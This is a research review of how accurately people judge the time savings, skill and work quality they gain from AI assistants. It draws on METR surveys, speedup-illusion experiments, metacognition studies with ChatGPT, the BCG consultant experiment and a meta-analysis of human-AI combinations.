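Experiments are becoming harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI, so METR has also turned to surveys. In May 2026, METR published the answers of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work to themselves, their team or their managers. One was how long they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The median answers to these three were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

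A person can do tasks three times as fast with AI without producing three times as much value, because AI changes which tasks they do. In an analysis of its own staff's work, METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would have taken 20 hours, 16 of coding and four of meetings, so fitting it into eight hours looks like a gain of 2.5 times.

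But suppose that before she had AI, she also spent four hours coding and four hours in meetings. With AI, she could finish that day's work in five hours, only 1.6 times as fast. She spends the other three hours on coding that did not seem worth doing before. Because she codes four times as fast, she does what would once have taken her 12 hours. If this extra work is a quarter as valuable as her usual work, it adds the equivalent of three hours to her original eight, making her day about 1.4 times as valuable as before.

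All of these figures describe the same day. She could truthfully say she was four times as fast at coding, but her employer would be wrong to expect four times the benefit.

*Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (Mealha, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 10,000 employees in which 64% said they had used AI to complete work they could not have done alone. They can say whether that work was valuable, but not how many times faster they did it, because they have no unaided time to compare with.

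The staff analysis used 5,305 records of sessions in which seven METR employees worked with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model read summaries of the sessions and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR divided this estimate by the time the employees had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to about 13 for another.

METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit on the real gain. People use Claude Code for tasks where they expect it to help, and the records leave out the rest of their work. The AI model also tended to give longer estimates than people did. Several employees estimated their own time savings for a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the figures calculated from the records. So people's own estimates aren't always higher than those from other methods, although these employees worked for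 the organisation best known for warning that such estimates are too high.

One employee also reviewed eight pieces of finished work. About 47% of the time the eight would have taken by hand was for tasks the employee would not have done without AI. METR calls time-consuming but not very valuable work "Cadillac tasks".

METR gives several reasons to doubt its larger survey as well. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The staff may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, but METR admits that they may also have overcorrected or do different kinds of work.

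METR also examined the answers of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. It could see some of the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two other claims did not fit its impression of what agents could do. It thought another respondent's agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but that this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

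The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to do so. The respondents' answers were mostly consistent with one another, but someone who always overestimates the benefits of AI would also give consistent answers.

The median answer, three times as fast, means a 60-minute task takes 20 minutes, a time saving of 67%. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their saving by about 40 percentage points. If the survey respondents were wrong by the same amount, their real saving would be about 27%, and they would be only 1.4 times as fast. The error may well differ with newer tools and different people.

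### The speedup illusion on short tasks

People also overestimate how much time AI saves on much smaller tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total, all in the United States. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a short thank-you message. Each task had an easy version and a harder one. Participants who used AI had a chatbot based on GPT-4o on the same page.

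In the second study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take them, and 1,001 people did the tasks. The researchers decided at random who would work alone and who would use the chatbot. They call the result a speedup illusion, which they define as follows:

t̂<sub>H</sub> − t̂<sub>A</sub> > t<sub>H</sub> − t<sub>A</sub>

Here t<sub>H</sub> is the average time people take alone and t<sub>A</sub> is their average time with AI. A hat marks the time they expect to take. The left side is the expected saving and the right side is the actual saving, both given in seconds in the table.

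| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Working with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was small enough to be due to chance. People estimated fairly accurately how long they would take alone, but they thought AI would be about twice as fast as it was. This overestimate accounted for almost 90% of the gap between the expected and actual savings.

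By this definition, people can have the illusion even when AI speeds them up. Someone who expects to save an hour and saves 40 minutes has it. Developers using the latest agents could therefore be much faster than they were without AI and still overestimate the gain.

On the easy tasks, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with the chatbot. In a companion paper with 1,237 participants, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI saved 26 seconds on harder tasks and made no clear difference on easy ones. The three tasks with a clear saving were thinking of ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text.

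Yu and colleagues divide the time with AI into three parts:

t<sub>A</sub> = t<sub>P</sub> + t<sub>M</sub> + t<sub>R</sub>

Using a chatbot takes time because people have to write prompts, wait for the model, and read and use its response. In the larger paper, prompting took 48.7 seconds and dealing with the response took 37.6. In the companion paper, the wait was only 2.9 seconds, so a faster model would have made little difference. People copied 41% of the prompts in the larger paper straight from the instructions, but the exchanges were still slow.

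The expected time of 43.3 seconds is close to the time people needed to wait for a response and deal with it. They may have pictured the answer arriving and forgotten the time needed to ask for it. The match could also be a coincidence, since Yu and colleagues did not ask people how they made their predictions.

Participants who were asked to imagine help from another, highly intelligent person expected to save only about 11 seconds. The error therefore seems specific to AI rather than a general belief that delegating work is quick.

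Yu and colleagues compared group averages. About half of the people who made predictions also did tasks, but the researchers did not compare individuals' predictions with their own times, so they can't say how many people had the illusion. They also required everyone in the AI group to use the chatbot at least once, even to add two numbers. But participants in the first study, who could choose whether to use AI, still used it on 38% of the easy tasks. A separate group, asked what they would do, chose AI for only 20%.

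### Whether using AI corrects the mistake

In the third study, the illusion persisted despite practice, which made people slightly worse at judging. The researchers told some of the 592 participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone. All of them then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had just used AI chose it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had just worked alone.

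A control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead of doing the first two tasks, and then used AI about as often as the people who had worked alone. So the difference arose because using AI made people more likely to use it again, not because working alone discouraged them from using it.

People who had already used AI also agreed less strongly that the tasks were faster to do alone, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants in general still tended to agree, so after doing some easy tasks, many seem to have known that AI would not be quicker at them.

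Yu and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which people overestimate the time AI saves, use it more and become even less accurate. The third study supports one step of the loop over a few minutes. It can't show that the loop continues for weeks, and the extra use has simpler explanations. People may just carry on with what they were doing, or find the chatbot easier to use once they have tried it.

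### Less effort without less time

In their companion paper, Yu and colleagues suggest that work can feel faster with AI because people confuse saving effort with saving time. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot and reads the reply may take as long as they would have alone, but they think less hard and so may not notice the time passing.

The researchers measured effort with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire in which people rate how demanding and stressful a task was. Their first and second studies gave opposite results. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more effort.

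| | Working alone | Working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, participants chose whether to use AI | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| Study 2, researchers assigned AI at random | 2.36 | 1.74 |

In Study 1, people who used AI reported slightly more effort. In Study 2, AI reduced effort by 0.62 points. Study 2 is better evidence of AI's effect because its groups differed only by chance before they started. In Study 1, people probably did the tasks they found easy on their own and used AI for the ones they found hard. If so, tasks done with AI would have felt more demanding even if AI had made each one easier.

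The ratings fit this explanation. People who chose to work alone found the work easier than people who had to work alone, and people who chose AI found the work harder than people who had to use it. The comparison between studies is rough, partly because the researchers removed wrong and careless answers from Study 2. Some people in Study 1 may also have tried a task themselves before asking the chatbot, and so made both kinds of effort.

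People's predictions in Study 2 are also consistent with a confusion between effort and time. They correctly expected work with AI to take little effort, predicting a rating of 1.76 when the actual rating was 1.74. But they wrongly expected it to take little time, as they would have if they had estimated the time from the effort.

But neither paper tested the idea directly. A test would have to change the effort of using AI while keeping the time the same, and see whether people's time estimates changed. Study 3 also raises a difficulty, because using AI changed people's beliefs about time but had no clear effect on their beliefs about effort. They may already have known that AI was easy to use, but that doesn't explain why using it made them think it was faster.

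The developers in METR's 2025 trial gave mixed reports about how much effort work with AI took. One said it "felt like less effort", another said they had not really thought about some of the problems, and a third noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues therefore listed ease of use among the possible causes of the slowdown for which they had no clear evidence. They also found that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial, and thought a mistaken belief about speed was probably not the only reason.

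In ordinary jobs, any saving in effort may be hard to notice. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI said they spent less time searching for information and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort. Employees can use the effort they save on one task for another, so this doesn't contradict Study 2.

People who use AI without saving time aren't necessarily making a mistake if it makes their work easier. Someone may reasonably spend ten extra seconds to avoid writing a thank-you message. The lack of time savings matters more when an employer pays for AI to save time, or when someone plans a day around hours that AI won't save.

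### Which tasks and tools the illusion applies to

To demonstrate the speedup illusion, researchers need to know both the saving people expect and the saving they get. METR's trial and the studies by Yu and colleagues provide both, but for a narrow range of work:

| | METR, early 2025 | Yu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 16 experienced developers | Adults in the United States |
| Work | Coding tasks averaging two hours, in large and familiar projects | Everyday tasks of under five minutes |
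| Tools | Mainly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | A chatbot based on GPT-4o |
| Saving people expected | 24% | 56% |
| Saving people got | None (19% slower) | 8%, possibly due to chance |

The studies have little in common except that people overestimated how much AI sped up their work, which makes it more likely that people make the same error in other kinds of work. But nobody has shown this for the long reports, spreadsheets and research that many people now give to agents. METR wrote in May 2026 that it knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

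Newer tools could widen or narrow the gap between felt and real time savings. If an agent finishes a day's work in ten minutes, the real saving could match what people expect. But they may also come to expect more, and it is harder to guess how long a whole project would have taken by hand than a single bug fix.

### What workers tell their employers

The developers in METR's trial had little reason to exaggerate, so their estimates were probably sincere. Employees may have more to gain by exaggerating. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that workers feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that employees are lying about how much it has helped them.

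Other surveys suggest that some people misrepresent their use of AI, but mostly how skilled they are rather than how much time they save. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey by the software company WalkMe, which found that employees had largely stopped pretending to be AI experts. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggested that this showed unearned confidence rather than progress. In another survey, reported by CIO Dive, nearly half of Gen Z workers admitted overstating their AI skills, compared with 13% of Baby Boomers.

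The evidence for honest mistakes about time is therefore stronger than the evidence for deliberate lies. Either could mislead employers, and so could workers who report the time AI saves without subtracting the time they spend fixing its output. In a survey by Workday, which sells software for human resources, 85% of respondents said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, according to Axios' *Sure, AI is speeding up work — it's also creating more* (2026). About 37% of that time went on correcting, rewriting and checking the results. A worker who reports saving five hours may therefore have gained just over three.

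*The AI efficiency puzzle* describes a survey by Section, a company that sells AI training, in which more than 40% of top executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week. Among employees, 40% said it saved them no time. The survey did not measure anyone's time. Both groups could be right, because executives may do more of the reading and writing that AI can speed up, but executives may also be more optimistic about a technology they have chosen to buy.

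A few respondents can have a large effect on the totals in such surveys. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours that workers reported saving. In METR's survey, the most extreme claims looked the least believable on inspection. If the 9% in the Northeastern survey really saved half as much time as they said, the national total would fall by more than a quarter.

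## Felt competence and measured performance

People who use an assistant can misjudge both how long they took and how well they did. Metacognition, which means judging one's own thinking and performance, involves separate judgements of whether a particular answer is right and how well one is doing overall. Someone who gets 13 questions right on a 20-question test might be surest of those 13 and still believe she got 17 right. She would know where to look for mistakes but would expect to find only three instead of seven.

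As described earlier, people are not very good at judging a chatbot's individual answers. Their judgement of how well they did overall affects other decisions, such as whether to hand in a piece of work, ask a colleague to look at it or take on a harder job next time.

### The law-school admission experiments

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested the overall judgement with 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. In one problem, test-takers read a short argument about lie detectors and identify what its author implies. The paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, appeared online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025.

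In Study 1, 246 people in the United States worked on the problems using ChatGPT with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They had to send it at least one message per problem and could send as many as they liked. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved correctly. The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which 3,543 people worked on the same problems without AI.

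For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. They also promised participants a 50 pence bonus if their estimate was close to their real score.

| | People | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 1, earlier group without AI | 3,543 | 9.5 | – | – |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
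| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People with ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points higher than people without it in both studies, and they overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points. But in Study 2, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. ChatGPT raised scores and estimates by about the same amount, so it didn't change how accurately people judged their scores overall.

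In Study 1, the researchers' statistical analysis suggested that overconfidence was about twice as strong with AI. Study 2 did not confirm this, and its comparison is fairer because both groups had the same instructions and bonus. However, the researchers recruited 250 people for each group, then removed 43 from the group without AI and only five from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush probably score badly, so removing them may have made ChatGPT's benefit look smaller than it was.

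In Study 2, participants scored higher with ChatGPT but took about 52 minutes, compared with 25 without it, partly because they had to write to it about every problem and fill in an extra questionnaire.

### What people were wrong about

In Study 1, participants also estimated how many problems they would have solved without AI. The average answer was 11.61, so they believed ChatGPT had added 4.89 points. If they would really have scored the same as the earlier group, it added 3.53, and their overestimate has two parts:

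(11.61 − 9.45) + (4.89 − 3.53) = 2.16 + 1.36 = 3.52

About three-fifths of the error came from people overrating their own ability, and the rest from overrating ChatGPT's help. The split is rough because it relies on their guesses about a test they never took.

Participants thought ChatGPT alone would solve about 17 or 18 of the problems. When the researchers ran it 100 times, it averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. 59% of participants said they had relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. For them, estimating their own score was much the same as estimating ChatGPT's, so overrating ChatGPT was enough to make them overrate themselves.

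According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. Yet the 246 participants in Study 1 sent 11,944 prompts about 4,920 problems, an average of 2.4 per problem. A minority who sent many prompts may have raised this average, as may people who pasted the question and the answer options separately. After the researchers removed prompts that mostly copied the question, only 3,074 were left.

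People also overestimated their scores with newer models. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems of the same kind and help from one of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 or the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose problems so that each model would get half of them right. People given only GPT-5's answers scored 6.2 out of 10 but estimated 7.9. Their estimates barely correlated with their scores (about 0.1, compared with just over 0.3 in the earlier studies).

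Another group had to read gpt-oss-20b's full reasoning before seeing its answer. They overestimated their scores by 2.4 points, the most of any group, because they scored lower than the others but gave similar estimates. The reasoning may not be the cause, since only this group used the smaller model.

People's estimates of their own scores barely changed with the chatbot's accuracy. They thought they had got 83% to 86% right when the chatbot was right on 68% of the problems, and 79% when it was right on 50%. The problems differed, so the comparison is rough. But if people assume they get about 80% right with any chatbot, those using one that is right 95% of the time would underestimate their scores. The 4-point overestimate is therefore a poor guide to how people judge their work with today's much stronger models.

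Some people underestimate their scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students thought they had answered about 38% of a test correctly, when the average was 51%. Those without access to AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those with access estimated a gain of 3.0 points. The actual gain was 3.9 points. Using AI seems to have given these students a realistic idea of how much it helped, but brief practice did not correct people's beliefs about speed in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

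### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the weakest performers to overestimate themselves most. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) recounts that in the original 1999 research, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one.

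Some of the tendency for low scorers to overestimate themselves and high scorers to underestimate themselves can come from arithmetic alone. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test guesses that they got 13 right. Someone who scored 6 has guessed 7 points too high and someone who scored 16 has guessed 3 points too low, although neither knows anything about their own performance.

Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect vanished when people used AI. This is surprising at first, because the lowest scorers in Study 1 still overestimated themselves most:

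| Group by score | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 110 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 59 | 14 | 17.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 17.4 | 2.4 |
| Highest | 22 | 16 | 17.7 | 1.7 |

But someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than 4 points, and someone who scores 10 can overestimate by 10. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate overconfidence that everyone shares from a weak link between people's estimates and their skill:

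expected share of right answers = Φ(θ)

expected estimate of that share = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Here θ is a person's skill at the test, including any help from AI. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive b raises everyone's estimate. When σ is 1, estimates follow skill fully, and when it is higher, weak and strong performers give more similar estimates. The researchers count the pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

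| | b | σ | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Study 1, earlier group without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 1.69 to 1.88 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.93 to 1.36 |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.18 to 1.96 |

With the Study 1 figures for people without AI, the formula predicts that someone who scores 10 will estimate their score at 11 and someone who scores 16 will estimate between 14 and 15, so the weaker performer overestimates and the stronger one underestimates. With the figures for ChatGPT users, it predicts estimates of between 13 and 14 for a score of 10 and 18 for a score of 16, so both overestimate.

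The Dunning-Kruger effect vanished in the sense that σ was close to 1 for people who used ChatGPT. Study 2 is less conclusive than Study 1 because its two groups' intervals overlap and σ could be as high as 1.36 with ChatGPT. A weaker effect could still have been present.

### Whether ChatGPT just levelled the scores

Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have made participants about equally skilled at the test and equally unaware of how they had done. The scores in Study 1 are consistent with this. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's own average, and nobody scored above 16.

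If most people submit ChatGPT's answers, their scores are a poor measure of their own ability. Even the lowest group in the table averaged 10.8, which is more than the typical person scored without AI. That group may have included good reasoners who overruled right answers, as Ben did in the example at the start, and weak reasoners who happened to get wrong answers from ChatGPT.

The Dunning-Kruger effect concerns people's own skill, but neither study measured how well the ChatGPT users could solve the problems alone. It is therefore unclear whether weak reasoners became better at judging themselves or just stopped getting low scores. The second seems more likely, because ChatGPT gave them better answers but no feedback on which ones were right.

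### AI literacy and self-assessment

Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, because they gave higher estimates but did not get higher scores. The correlation between these ratings and overestimation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, so the ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants' ratings of their critical appraisal and practical use of AI had weaker correlations with overestimation, between 0.05 and 0.14.

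Aalto University overstates this result by calling it a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect. That effect relates people's self-assessments to their performance, but the correlation here is with how much they say they know about AI.

A correlation this small helps a little to predict who will overestimate, but it can't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. A simpler explanation is that some people rate themselves generously on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test scores. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes and colleagues found a similarly small tendency to overestimate more among people who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI, which is hard to explain if they described themselves accurately.

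Self-ratings may be a poor measure of what people know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competence with AI, combined three correlations between self-rated and tested AI literacy. The combined correlation was 0.055, which is not clearly different from zero, but all three correlations came from the same research programme.

Skill measured in other ways may be more useful. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. The people who gained most from the model were good at getting useful output from it, filtering that output and verifying it. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict how much people gained. The experiment measured performance, not how well people judged their own performance, so it doesn't contradict the correlation with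 self-rated literacy. To find out whether AI literacy improves self-assessment, researchers would have to train a randomly chosen group and then compare everyone's estimates with their scores.

### Steeper curve or separation

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues that AI improves people's output more than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the output. A novice who uses a chatbot to write a professional-looking contract, for example, may conclude that she has become good at contracts. On this account, people's confidence matches their ability no better than before, and possibly worse. Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling" and rejects the popular claim that AI makes the Dunning-Kruger curve steeper by making people who know least even more overconfident.

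Koch is right that the experiments don't support a steeper curve. In both groups in Study 2, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves more than the highest scorers did, but the difference was about half as large in the group that used ChatGPT, relative to the variation between people.

The evidence for decoupling is less direct. Koch's paper reviews other research and has no new data. It cites an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone. Shaw and Nave similarly found that confidence rose among people with access to a chatbot, even though the chatbot was often wrong. But in a multiple-choice test, a person's output is just their score, and Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether participants understood their answers. Koch also says that the gap between estimates and scores widens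 with AI, but it did not widen in Study 2.

Koch predicts that merely fluent explanations will raise users' confidence more than their calibration, while explanations that show where the user's reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration. *Explaining Too Much?* offers some support for the first prediction. People who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning with its answer trusted it more than those who saw only the answer, but they didn't score higher or judge their own scores more accurately.

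To separate the competing accounts, researchers could have everyone solve some problems and estimate their scores without AI, then give a random half a chatbot for a second set. If AI makes the curve steeper, overestimation should increase most among people who did worst alone. If AI only narrows the gaps between scores, people who did badly alone should judge their performance on the second set no more accurately than on the first, once the researchers adjust for the narrower gaps.

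Testing Koch's account would also require a measure of understanding, such as asking people to explain their answers or solve a variation on each problem without help. If Koch is right, people's estimates of their own ability should rise with the quality of the work they produce with AI, even when their understanding does not. The researchers could also give some people a more accurate chatbot than others. If both groups' estimates stayed at about 80%, people would be relying on a general belief about AI rather than on the quality of their own work.

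## The quality of the finished work

A chatbot can improve someone's work on one task and worsen it on another that looks equally hard. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with or without GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

### Consultants with GPT-4

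The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. The consultants had a reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus.

About half of them developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, from proposing ten ideas to writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do such work well from simple prompts. The other half used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers adjusted this task through several rounds of testing until GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

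| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 raised the quality of consultants' work by about a third, and the consultants who had done worst on an earlier task without AI gained the most. When product-design students rated individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored only 12% to 14% higher.

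On the brand task, 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 gave the right recommendation, compared with 84% of those without it. The gap is 19 percentage points, a relative fall of about 23%, although the paper's abstract describes the consultants with GPT-4 as 19% less likely to be right.

The prompting guide slightly improved work on the shoe task. On the brand task, consultants with the guide did worse than those with GPT-4 alone, although this difference could be due to chance. The consultants with the guide also finished fastest, so it may have led them to leave more of the analysis to GPT-4.

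### Why the consultants could not see the boundary

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard they would find it themselves, which is a poor guide to what a language model can do. Models of the time were good at generating ideas but could fail at basic arithmetic. Both assignments were ordinary consulting work, so consultants could not tell from the brand task itself that GPT-4 would struggle with it.

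GPT-4's answers also gave the consultants little warning of errors. The brand task included persuasive writing, which GPT-4 did well, so a consultant who saw a convincing argument might reasonably have assumed that the analysis behind it was sound. The researchers had found the limits of GPT-4's ability by testing it repeatedly, but the consultants had one attempt and did not know the right answer.

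Readers who chose the most coherent recommendation could easily have been misled in the same way. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. They gave wrong recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 roughly 7 out of 10, and right ones from consultants without it about 6.

The researchers tested only one task beyond GPT-4's abilities, and they chose it for that reason, so the experiment can't show how often AI makes consultants' work worse. Models have since become much stronger and can do more tasks. A current model might well notice the details in the interviews, in which case consultants who followed it would do better on the brand task. The result is still useful evidence of what can happen when people use AI for a task it can't do, but it doesn't show which tasks are beyond current models.

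### Better than the person, or better than both

The BCG experiment included no answers from GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 could do the shoe tasks from simple prompts, so it might have scored as well without the consultants. The experiment shows that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on those tasks, but it doesn't show that their involvement made the answers better than what GPT-4 would have produced alone.

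Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two tests. A combination achieves "augmentation" if it does better than the person alone, and "synergy" if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used a similar set-up for several tasks:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
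|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel review task, people working with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. On the bird task, the combination was more accurate than people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

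The right test depends on the decision being made. A worker deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know whether it will improve her own work. An employer who could give the whole task to an AI needs to know whether keeping a person involved improves the result. Handing over the whole task isn't always possible, because a law or safety rule may require a person to decide. The employer would also have to know in advance whether the person or the AI was better.

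Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the combination − average score it is compared with) ÷ standard deviation of scores

A positive g means that the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
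| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, on decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, on creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The results were clearly better for creating content, such as text or images, than for making decisions. However, only 34 of the 370 results concerned content, and the gain there over the better of the two alone could be due to chance.

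The last two rows matter most for the future because, as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where people do better with AI than alone but worse than the AI would do without them. Ben, in the example near the start, had the same problem.

### Whether the experiments are too pessimistic

These experiments are old by the standards of AI, and in more than 95% of the systems they tested, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. People may do better with a different division of labour, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, which is too few to settle the question.

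The participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups given such feedback, and these groups tended to do better. When the AI also explained its advice, g was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, although the positive estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

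None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. It is also unclear how far feedback makes the experiments more realistic. A programmer finds out within minutes whether code runs, but someone who writes a strategy report may never learn whether its advice was right.

People and AI do better together when they reach their answers separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people's diagnoses with those of AI models were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out. A physician who sees the AI's diagnosis first may repeat its error instead of judging the case independently.

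### A newer field experiment

Many organisations already give their staff AI, so some researchers now compare ways of using it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, reports an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The employees first worked in pairs to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half of the pairs had to meet by video, discuss the plan and ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript, while the others worked however they liked. Far fewer of the pairs with the fixed procedure produced a plan, and the plans they did produce were worse.

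Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about AI. Those who had followed the fixed procedure were also trained to treat AI as a "thought partner", and this training included comparing it to a smart intern. The other employees learned about Copilot's features. The best responses from the "thought partner" group were better than the best from the other group.

Neither result is strong evidence about how to use AI. One group worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon. An AI model graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to their length. Technical problems also disrupted the fixed procedure. Of the 165 participants whom the researchers could classify, 77 could not meet their partner and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. Because everyone had Copilot, the experiment also can't show whether Copilot improved their work.

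Farach and colleagues also cite research by Doshi and Hauser in which AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. A company that wants 50 distinct product ideas could therefore benefit less than it expects from improvements in each employee's list, because the lists may overlap more.

### What AI-written code is like now

A more recent measure of quality comes from software. Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge proposed changes into the project, and they may reject code that works if it is badly designed or hard to maintain. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Lu, Pan and colleagues (June 2026), presented a test of whether maintainers would merge changes written by AI. Their company, Cognition, makes the coding agent Devin.

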